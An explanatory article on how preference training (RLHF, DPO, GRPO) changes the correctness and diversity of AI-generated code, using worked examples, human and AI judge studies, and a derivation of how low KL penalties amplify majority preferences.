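# How training on human preferences affects the quality and diversity of generated code

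## How models learn from preferences, and how code is scored

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a request in ordinary language and writes a program in reply. Developers first train it on existing text and code. In a later stage, called preference training, a person or an automated system compares two of the model's programs, or scores one, and training then makes the better-rated kind of program more probable. This changes both the quality of the programs and how much they differ from one another when the model gets the same request many times. Preference training can make the programs better but also more alike.

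Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the largest sum of any non-empty run of neighbouring elements. For the list 2, −5, 4, 1 the answer is 5, from the last two elements. A model might reply with this:

```python
def max_run(nums):
    best = current = 0
    for n in nums:
        current = max(0, current + n)
        best = max(best, current)
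    return best
```

Many programmers will recognise the method. It keeps a running total and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative. Asked a second time, the same model might write something less familiar:

```python
from itertools import accumulate

def max_run(nums):
    totals = [0, *accumulate(nums)]
    lowest = accumulate(totals, min)
    return max(t - low for t, low in zip(totals[1:], lowest))
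```

This version computes the cumulative totals of the list and subtracts from each one the lowest total before it. It takes longer to read than the familiar program, but it is correct. For the list −3, −1, −2 it returns −1, while the familiar program returns 0, although no run in the list adds up to 0. The familiar program fails because `best` starts at zero and the loop never lets `current` fall below zero, so an empty run with a sum of zero counts as an answer.

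Training could reinforce either program, depending on how they are judged. A person comparing them at a glance could easily choose the familiar one, but it fails a test with an all-negative list. If the tests include no such list, both programs pass, and any difference in reward must come from something other than correctness.

### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model made by continuing this kind of training on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories. A model trained this way reproduces what programmers have written, including their common mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as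 a reason for further training, because a coding assistant should know the common mistakes well enough to correct them, but its own code should resemble the rarer high-quality code in its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each example given its prompt. This stage uses only good answers, without bad ones for comparison.

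To create a preference pair, developers sample two outputs for the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, and a judge labels one as preferred. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose the more helpful of two responses at each step. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They ran a new round of generating, judging and updating about once a week. When they applied this conversational training to models already fine-tuned on Python, scores on programming problems went up. They thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions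 in general.

Pairs alone cannot score a new program, so the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses them to train a reward model: a second network that predicts which output a judge would prefer. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that produces a single number. The link between that number and the judges' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

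P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two outputs for it, r(x, A) is the network's reward for A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a judge prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if 73 judges in 100 prefer the familiar program to the unusual one, the familiar program's fitted reward is higher by about 1.

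In this model, only the differences between rewards matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model under the training objective. The model also gives each output a single score for all judges, so disagreement appears only as a smaller difference between scores, which has consequences for minority preferences. The formula doesn't involve running the code. If most judges overlook the all-negative list, a reward model that ranks the faulty program first is accurate, because it has correctly predicted approval. Approval here means a person's judgment that an output is good, whether or not that judgment is right.

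The last step is optimisation. The model now generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an output, π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that π assigns to y given prompt x. E is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π generates. The reference model, π_ref, is the model that preference training starts from, normally the fine-tuned one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over prompts and over outputs sampled from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π puts more weight on outputs that π_ref rarely produces. Beta (β) sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

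A small beta permits large changes from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the familiar program 10 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 100 per cent. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If the change raises the average reward by 1, the gain far exceeds the penalty at a beta of 0.1, which is 0.23. At a beta of 1, the penalty is 2.3, which is more than the gain.

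Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The penalty is still used. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a KL term in the reinforcement learning of a programming model made by Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name.

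### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the model, scores them, and compares each score with a prediction from another network, the value function. It makes outputs that score above the prediction more probable, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the exact solution of the objective above, trains on a stored set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples. It increases the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, using the reference model as the baseline.

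Standard GRPO can reward a trivial improvement in style as strongly as a working solution, because it divides each output's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one of four programs passes the tests, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the passing program's normalised score is 1.73. If all four programs are correct but one is very slightly tidier, and the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.02, the tidier program's normalised score is also 1.73. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

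DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so training can make the preferred output less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A reference model assigns three outputs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 minimizes the DPO loss, even though it mostly produces the third output, which wasn't in the preference pair. SFT on the preferred output would have pushed that output's probability towards 1.

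This case is an idealised limit with a single pair, but Yin and colleagues saw probability move the same way in practice when they trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,500 pairs about correctness or efficiency. SFT raised the probability of the preferred programs. DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected programs, with the rejected ones falling fastest. The freed probability went to the programs that were already most likely under the model, so the effect on code quality depends on how good those programs are.

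### Four sources of reward

All of these algorithms can take their judgments from very different places, and the phrase "human feedback" often covers several at once.

Paid annotators are the original source of preferences, and they can weigh qualities that nobody has written a test for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general model with strong coding abilities, mentions workers from data-work platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists both software code and preference data used during reinforcement learning. These statements show that annotators' choices still enter the training of a leading model, but because they concern the model as a whole, they don't show how many of those choices are between programs.

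Users of a deployed model give judgments without being asked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor puts a version of its Composer model into production, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model as often as every five hours. The reported results for one improvement made this way include a 2.28 per cent rise in how often the agent's edits persisted in the codebase and a 3.13 per cent fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Unlike annotators, users have a real task at stake, but an edit may persist only because nobody has yet run into its fault.

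An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI relies on automated checks, which they call reward models, when training models to generate code. They compare these checks with a trained AI code reviewer, which suggests that at least some are AI judges, though the term could also cover tests. A check used in training should catch as many possible mistakes as it can, even if it raises false alarms, and it can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer would lack. A deployed reviewer has to limit false alarms because too many drive users away. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a generator trained too hard against one checker may produce overly cautious or stylised code.

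Tests are the only source of reward that involves no human opinion at the moment of scoring. Training runs the program on prepared inputs and computes the reward from the results. People still choose the inputs and expected outputs, so their oversights affect the reward.

Current code models appear to learn mostly from automatic scoring in simulated tasks, with human preferences as an addition. Jackson and colleagues present a method for learning from users, but still call simulated coding environments the primary way of training models like Composer. For Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, on code, added a short SFT phase and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. The reward covered correctness, succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles, with further rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor's staff also watched for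 odd habits, such as long trains of thought left in code comments, and occasionally added rewards to correct them. Rewards like these let human preferences influence the model without the use of preference pairs.

OpenAI described a similar mix of aims in May 2025 for codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent. It used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to train the model to write code that mirrors human style and reviewers' preferences, and to keep running tests until they pass. Other developers apply further reinforcement learning to models that have already had it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model built from Kimi K3, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The further training raised its score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent. In *SWE-1.7*, which covers the preceding model,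 Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) identify entropy collapse as one of two main problems of long training runs. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, so its collapse is a loss of variety.

These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they do not show how much each kind of reward contributed. An experiment on a chat model trained on annotators' choices may therefore be a poor guide to a coding agent trained mainly on the results of running code, and vice versa.

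### What counts as good code, and as varied code

A program must first be correct, meaning that it does what the request asked. In practice, it counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Chen and colleagues argued for this standard over the older practice of measuring textual similarity to a reference solution, because many different-looking programs can do the same job. They found that similarity scores for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and noted that developers themselves judge code by tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. With so few tests, the all-negative list could easily be missing, and the faulty program above would count as correct. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists this dependence on test quality among the weaknesses of scoring by execution.

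Code quality includes correctness, readability, efficiency in time and memory, security, and maintainability, which is how easily somebody else can change the code later. Yin and colleagues built separate preference datasets for correctness, security, "code smell" (patterns that hint at trouble in maintenance), efficiency, complexity and conciseness. They argue that it is possible to check whether a solution is optimal for the first three, but that for the others there may always be a better program that nobody has found. Cursor's researchers add that developers care about speed, cost and the agent's behaviour during a session. A program can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. For example, the familiar version of `max_run` is easier to read than the other version but gives a wrong answer.

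Diversity also needs to be divided into four levels. Programs can differ in wording, such as when one names a variable `running` and another names it `current`. They can differ in syntax, such as using recursion instead of a loop. They can differ in behaviour, returning different results for at least one input. And they can differ in algorithm, the method they use to reach the result.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure diversity in wording by counting distinct sequences of four tokens. For syntax, they compare the programs' parse trees after replacing all names with standard ones, so that renaming a variable has no effect. For behaviour, they run every program on the same inputs and compare the full lists of outputs. Their main measure, effective semantic diversity, reflects how many different behaviours appear among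 the programs that run validly.

The familiar program in the example can be repaired by starting `best` and `current` at the first element, looping over the rest and replacing `max(0, current + n)` with `max(n, current + n)`. Its outputs then match those of the unusual program on every permitted input, so a behavioural measure counts the two as the same even though they use different algorithms. When a request fixes the right result for every input, all correct programs behave alike, and any difference in behaviour comes from errors. Shypula and colleagues avoid this by using open-ended tasks, which describe the inputs and let the model decide what to compute. Tests that miss an edge case make wrong programs look correct, but Shypula and colleagues observe that they can only make programs look less diverse than they are.

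### Pass@k, and why variety matters

The standard score for generated code takes repeated attempts into account. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing k programs once and checking them gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-program selections that contain no passing program. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 56 of them consist entirely of failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For a whole benchmark, the scores of the individual problems are averaged.

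A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate, here 0.2, and gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, well below 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, though the error shrinks with larger samples. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where 50 of 200 programs pass, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 0.948 and the shortcut gives 0.944.

Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. The variety of the samples also matters. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and for one mid-sized Codex model the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues explain that samples are more diverse at high temperature, and the score depends only on whether any sample is correct.

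Models with identical single-attempt scores can also differ in variety. Suppose two models attempt the same two problems. Model A solves each problem with probability 0.5 on every independent attempt, while model B always solves one problem and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5 averaged over the two problems. With ten attempts, model A fails a given problem only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.5^10, so its pass@10 is about 0.999. Model B's pass@10 is still 0.5, because more attempts don't help it solve the second problem.

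The two models are equally good on average for a user who takes only the first program. The difference between them matters only if something can pick out a program that works. A later version of Codex, fine-tuned on correctly implemented functions, solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with a single sample and produced at least one passing program for 77.5 per cent within a hundred samples. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the hundred by the model's average confidence in the tokens, without running the tests, the chosen program passed for 44.5 per cent of the problems.

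Variety also matters during training. Suppose GRPO then trains both models with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. A group of ten samples from model A almost always contains both successes and failures, so training makes the successes more probable. Model B's samples all pass on one problem and all fail on the other. No sample scores above its group's average, so model B learns nothing from the reward on either problem, including the one it cannot solve.

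## What people approve of when they compare code

A preference label records which of two programs a judge chose, but not why. A developer may pick the familiar version of `max_run` because it worked on several lists, without thinking to try an all-negative one, or just because it was easier to read. The value of the labels therefore depends on what people notice when they compare code, how long they look, and whether they run it.

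### Correctness, speed and security

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested developers on pairs of programs, most of which have a known better answer. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs. In 660 of them, one program is correct and the other fails an extensive set of tests. In 352, both programs work but one needs fewer processor instructions. In 207, one program contains a flaw that a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) flags as a security risk, and the other doesn't. The remaining 145 pairs have no objective answer and record only which program developers would rather use.

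Eighteen developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so a pair took 23.4 person-minutes in total, which would cost about $6 at California's minimum wage. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that 15.1 to 40.3 per cent of the tasks remained unsolved, depending on the category.

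That figure counts an undecided pair as half right, so it mixes pairs where the developers saw no difference with pairs where they chose the worse program. Readers can separate the two kinds of pairs using the published uncertainty ranges. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Quality | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program | Published accuracy | Best AI judge tested (2024) |
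|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Efficiency | 69.6 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Security | 22.7 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 59.7 | 99.5 |

The developers judged correctness more accurately than any model Liu and colleagues tried, and they rarely preferred the faulty program. Their results may overstate how well they find bugs, because people wrote all the correct programs and language models wrote all the faulty ones. A developer could sometimes have chosen correctly from style alone.

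The weak results on efficiency and security have different causes and would affect training differently. On security, the developers judged most pairs to be ties, but when they did choose a program, they were right 87 per cent of the time. A tie produces no preference pair, so a model trained on their judgments would learn little about security. On efficiency, they chose a program in nearly every pair, and in a fifth of all pairs they chose the slower one. Each of those choices would become a label that rewards slower code.

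The developers' confidence ratings did not reveal the problem. None of them reported low confidence in any category, and they rated their confidence "very high" more often on security (19.2 per cent) than on efficiency (11.3 per cent), although they could tell the programs apart far less often on security. Spending more time on efficiency and security pairs (about 9 minutes) than on correctness pairs (6.8 minutes) didn't close the gap either. Their notes suggest that this is because a developer can check correctness by trying the program out, but needs specialised knowledge to judge speed or security.

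The best AI judge's near-perfect security score probably overstates its ability. An automatic tool already recognises the flaws in the test, and seven of the ten larger models scored above 90 per cent, so the cases were probably easy for a model trained on a lot of text about common vulnerabilities. The AI judges' correctness scores are also dated, because the models are from 2024 and much stronger ones now exist. The human results should stay relevant for longer, but they come from generalist programmers whom the researchers had told which quality to judge. An annotator told only to "choose the better answer" has less reason to look for a security flaw.

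### Following instructions

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF* (first circulated in 2025 as *Vibe Checker*), looked for the qualities that best explain how people vote on code outside a laboratory, where they can reward whatever they like. They took their ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its coding section had collected more than 800,000 votes, which the site combines into an Elo rating for each model. The rating rises when the model wins comparisons and falls when it loses them.

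Zhong and colleagues suspected that voters care about instructions that have nothing to do with whether the code works. To measure this, they started from the 800-odd rules of a popular Python linter (a program that checks code against style conventions) and settled on 30 instructions that software can verify automatically. One limits the length of every line, another limits the number of branches in each function, and another demands a particular format for documentation. They added such instructions to existing programming problems and tested 31 models on them. Then they calculated how closely the models' human ratings followed a combined score:

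combined score = α · IF + (1 − α) · Func

Here IF is the model's success at following an added instruction, Func is its pass@1 on the original problems, and α is the weight on instruction following. The score measures only correctness at α = 0 and only instruction following at α = 1.

The score combining instruction following and correctness matched human ratings better than either did alone. For everyday programming tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 0.4 when the researchers compared the scores and 0.7 when they compared only the models' rankings. On its own, instruction following predicted the rankings better than correctness did, with a correlation coefficient more than 0.1 higher. For programming-contest problems, correctness was the better predictor.

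Zhong and colleagues chose α after seeing the ratings, from a range that includes 0 and 1, so the best mixture was guaranteed to do at least as well as either component alone. The real evidence is its clear margin over both, with similar weights on two different sets of problems. The correlation is across models, not individual votes. A model that keeps to a line limit may be better at many other things that voters like, so the result doesn't show that any voter chose a program because it obeyed an instruction. It does show that test results alone leave out a large part of what people reward. Zhong and colleagues cite a stronger example from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested snippets as they work. Its rankings of models have a weak or even negative correlation with scores on popular test-based benchmarks.

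Correctness and instruction following can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five extra instructions to the request, the average pass rate on the everyday tasks fell by 5.8 per cent of its original value. When they introduced the instructions one at a time over a conversation, it fell by 9.3 per cent, although models then followed the instructions more reliably. None of the instructions changed what the program was supposed to do. A user who asks for tidier code in this way may get code that works less often.

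### Where experts disagree

Many choices in code have no clear standard like a line limit, which a program either respects or doesn't. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied four such choices in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*: how many comments a program has, how far it is split into separate functions, how it trades computing time against memory, and how readable it is. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of these respects. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

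Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Two people who picked whole numbers from 0 to 5 uniformly at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts differed least on readability, by 1.49 points. On comments they differed by 1.93, almost the same as random ratings.

The experts' disagreement may reflect firm but opposite tastes, which can produce the same average gap as careless answers. All of them had earned a perfect score on a screening task that asked them to identify, for example, the more heavily commented program in a pair. In one example, both programs generate Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with a comment on nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and gave it a 5, while the other two gave a 1. The sparsely commented function also crashes when its input is 0, but raters comparing comments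 have no reason to look for that fault.

When developers disagree about a pair of programs, the label used for preference training depends heavily on who rated it. Liu and colleagues found such disagreement when they asked developers simply which of two programs they would use. They started with 309 tasks and three developers per pair, and kept the 145 pairs on which the developers' preferences did not conflict. Discarding the others makes a cleaner benchmark, but it also removes the cases in which developers want different things.

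AI judges do not reproduce these tastes reliably. Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate the same pairs and measured how far each rating fell from the experts' average. The distance ranged from 1.25 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 1.89 for DeepSeek-GRM-16B. The distance between experts was 1.74, but an average of three experts is easier to match than one expert's rating, since it usually lies nearer the middle of the scale. A model can do fairly well by always leaning moderately in the more popular direction.

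Of the five models, gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the overall distribution of ratings closest to the experts', using each point on the scale about as often as they did. But on individual pairs it was the second furthest from them, at 1.85. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that it judged like a person, even though it often gave high ratings to different programs than the experts did.

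### Comments, order and other surface cues

Comments change how a program looks but not what it does, and an inaccurate comment can make faulty code seem right. Liu and colleagues tested how comments affected two AI judges that they had trained from small Mistral models. They had removed comments from the training data, and normally removed them from the test pairs too. When they left comments in the test pairs, accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent for one judge and from 59.5 to 53.3 per cent for the other. Accuracy in judging efficiency and security hardly changed.

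Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments disguised the faults. The judges may also have done worse partly because their training data contained no comments. When the researchers trained the judges with comments as well, the first judge's accuracy on correctness fell further, to 52.1 per cent, while the second's recovered to 60.5, so this experiment doesn't settle the question. They did not run the same comparison on people, so their results don't show how large the effect is on human judges.

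The order in which the programs appear can matter even more. Mokhova and colleagues showed each pair to 13 models twice, swapping the programs the second time. When asked in the standard way, three of the models almost never chose the same program in both orders, so they were choosing by position. The most consistent model, gpt-5-mini, chose the same program 63 per cent of the time. These pairs differ only in matters of taste, so a judge with no strong preference may choose by position here even if it would not when one program has an obvious bug. But a developer who collects labels from such a judge gets a confident-looking answer in either case.

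Asking an AI judge what it values is not a reliable way to predict which code it will choose. Mokhova and colleagues also described the two options in words, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and compared the model's answer with its choice between the actual programs. For gpt-5-mini, the two matched in only a quarter of cases, when random choices would match in about half. A judge's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to the preferences a model learns from its labels.

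### What changes when judges can run the code

The judges discussed so far mostly read the code. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that reading is often not enough, and they built a voting site that runs the code. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site executes both programs. The user can click through the resulting web pages, play the games or edit the code before voting for one program, a tie, or "both bad". The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so that neither model gains an advantage from speed.

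In one example, a user asks for a gallery website and gets two programs. Both look reasonable as source code, and it is hard to tell which is better. When they run, one produces a working grid of high-resolution pictures and the other produces a much worse page.

Over five months the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models that were current in early 2025. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code ran. This filter makes the votes better informed, but it leaves no matching group of people who voted after only reading the code, so the votes can't show how often running a program changes a person's mind.

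The researchers did make that comparison for AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, including screenshots. The judges had three options: A, B or tie. Most improved when they saw the results:

| AI judge | Accuracy from code alone (%) | Accuracy with execution results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
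| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

The gains were largest for code with visual output. On requests for diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4 to 76.5 per cent. InternVL3-78B and a smaller model from the same family got worse, so extra evidence helps only a judge that can interpret it.

The human votes look fairly consistent. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. They ran every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voter 80.4 per cent of the time and the other 86.0 per cent, while the two programmers agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time. They therefore agreed with the original voters about as often as with each other. Most disagreements were over pairs of programs that both ran but handled inputs, error messages or the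 sequence of screens differently.

Agreement among people doesn't show that code is correct. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the ten models by these votes. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the coding votes on LMArena but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores programs by tests. They attributed the weaker correlation to BigCodeBench covering only Python. With ten models, neither figure is precise. Close agreement between rankings based on votes and on tests would also be surprising, because over a third of the requests on the site were for web design, where much of what a user wants is hard to test.

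Execution results are not enough to predict these votes. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the same votes, and the model predicted 60.4 per cent of them correctly when asked for an overall choice. The paper's method has the model write a list of criteria for the task, compare the two programs on each one, and discard any verdict that changes when their order is reversed. It also gives the model written guidance on where its choices tend to differ from people's. The full method raised accuracy to 66.3 per cent, and the guidance alone raised it to 64.4 per cent.

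Part of the gap between AI judges and people comes from weighing the same qualities differently, and plain instructions can narrow it. The instructions are weaker evidence about why people vote as they do. Voters rarely explained their choices at length, and Li and colleagues had a language model infer the reasons from the votes. Those inferred reasons can improve predictions even if they aren't the voters' real ones.

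Their data also allow a rare comparison of how the order of the programs affects people and an AI judge. Before the filtering step, the model favoured the first program in 44.4 per cent of its verdicts on individual criteria and the second in 31.5 per cent. The human votes split 45.0 to 43.4 per cent, which suggests that order has little overall effect on people.

One comparison that Li and colleagues print in full shows how much a judge can miss when it only reads the code. The prompt asked for a C++ program that draws Rule 30, a pattern in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The unaided model preferred a program by Gemini 2.0 Flash to one by OpenAI's o1 because it was simpler and avoided colour codes. But the Gemini program, as printed, does not implement Rule 30, because it gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of neighbours.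 It draws a single mark moving diagonally across the screen instead of a widening, irregular triangle.

CriterAlign chose the o1 program, which does implement the rule. The main reasons Li and colleagues give are the program's colours, steady layout and consistent treatment of cells at the edges, though the pattern never reaches an edge in the 20 generations it prints. The method chose correctly without identifying the fault in the other program that should have decided the comparison. A person who ran both programs and knew what Rule 30 looks like would have seen that fault immediately.

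Running the code helps most with this kind of fault, because it appears on the first try. Most BigCodeArena users did little more than that. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which they interacted with a running interface, 72 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5 per cent lasted more than two minutes. In half a minute, a user can notice a blank page or a button that does nothing, but will rarely find out that a program becomes very slow on a million records. A security hole in a login form is also easy to miss, because the form looks and works just like a safe one.

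Human approval is therefore a good guide to faults that show up in ordinary use, a weaker guide to speed and the handling of unusual inputs, and a poor guide to security unless the judge is a specialist. More time helps people judge how code handles unusual inputs, but they can still get it wrong. Developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent nearly seven minutes on each pair of programs they compared for correctness and knew they were looking for errors, yet they failed to settle on the correct program in about a quarter of cases. The faulty `max_run` fails only on all-negative lists, so most people would approve it after a 30-second trial.

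## How training turns a majority preference into a near-uniform output

Judges often disagree about which of two programs is better. Suppose six in ten prefer the familiar `max_run`. With the values of beta that developers usually choose, the training objective favours a model that writes `max_run` almost every time, rather than about six times in ten.

### The derivation

For a single prompt, preference training looks for the model π that maximises

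Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

This is the objective introduced earlier, with the averages written out as sums over all possible outputs y. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the result into the objective leaves

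β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best model is π*. This holds for DPO as well as for RLHF with a reward model, because DPO comes from the same formula.

For two outputs A and B, taking the ratio of their probabilities removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

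The rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of judges prefers A, the fitted rewards satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p, which means that exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p). So

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Training multiplies the model's odds by the judges' odds when beta is 1, and by the judges' odds raised to the tenth power when beta is 0.1.

### Two styles, and a hidden bug

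In a constructed example, A and B are equally good programs in different styles, and the reference model writes each half the time. The table shows the share of outputs that would be A at the optimum.

| Judges who prefer A | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

If 60 per cent of judges prefer style A, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and raising 1.5 to the tenth power gives about 58. Style B almost disappears, although four judges in ten preferred it and nothing is wrong with it. Even if the reference model wrote B nine times in ten, the trained model would write A 87 per cent of the time.

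In a second constructed example, A is the familiar `max_run`, which has a hidden bug that makes it fail on all-negative lists, and B is the correct but less readable version. Suppose 70 per cent of judges miss the bug and choose A because it is easier to read, while the other 30 per cent notice it and choose B. After training with a beta of 0.1, the buggy program makes up more than 99.9 per cent of outputs, and the correct one appears about once in 4,800 attempts. The reference model wrote correct code half the time, but a hundred attempts by the trained model would have a 2 per cent chance of including a correct program.

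If 70 per cent of judges instead notice the bug and choose the correct program, by the same arithmetic that program makes up more than 99.9 per cent of the outputs. The trained model then produces the correct program much more often than the judges chose it.

When judges are almost evenly split, a small shift in their preferences greatly changes the outputs. If the share who choose the buggy program rises from 45 to 55 per cent, its share of the outputs at a beta of 0.1 rises from 12 to 88 per cent. To dominate the outputs, the buggy program must also appeal to enough of the judges who miss the bug. If the 70 per cent who miss it prefer A's style by 60 to 40, only 42 per cent of all judges choose A, and it falls to about 4 per cent of outputs.

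How often the majority prefers the worse program depends on what the judges are looking for. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the majority of developers seldom chose the faulty program, but they chose the slower one in about a fifth of the efficiency pairs. Amplifying those majorities would usually favour correct code, but it would also reinforce the preference for the slower program in those efficiency pairs.

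### Majorities and proportional shares

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse this effect with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their Proposition 3.1 considers a population in which a share p prefers output y to output y′. The optimal model then satisfies

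π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

with 1 − p in place of p for y′. Dividing one expression by the other gives the odds formula above. The comparison that interests Slocum and colleagues is with proportional representation, where a model would produce each output about as often as people prefer it. They report that published values of beta typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's shares to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. An 80 per cent majority becomes 99.9999 per cent of outputs at a beta of 0.1.

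They also prove a version for more than two outputs, in which p is the share of people who like an output best. If people's rankings fit an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, as this version assumes, an output can dominate without majority support. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a function in any of five styles, and 28 per cent of judges like the first best while 18 per cent favour each of the others. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model uses the first style 95 per cent of the time.

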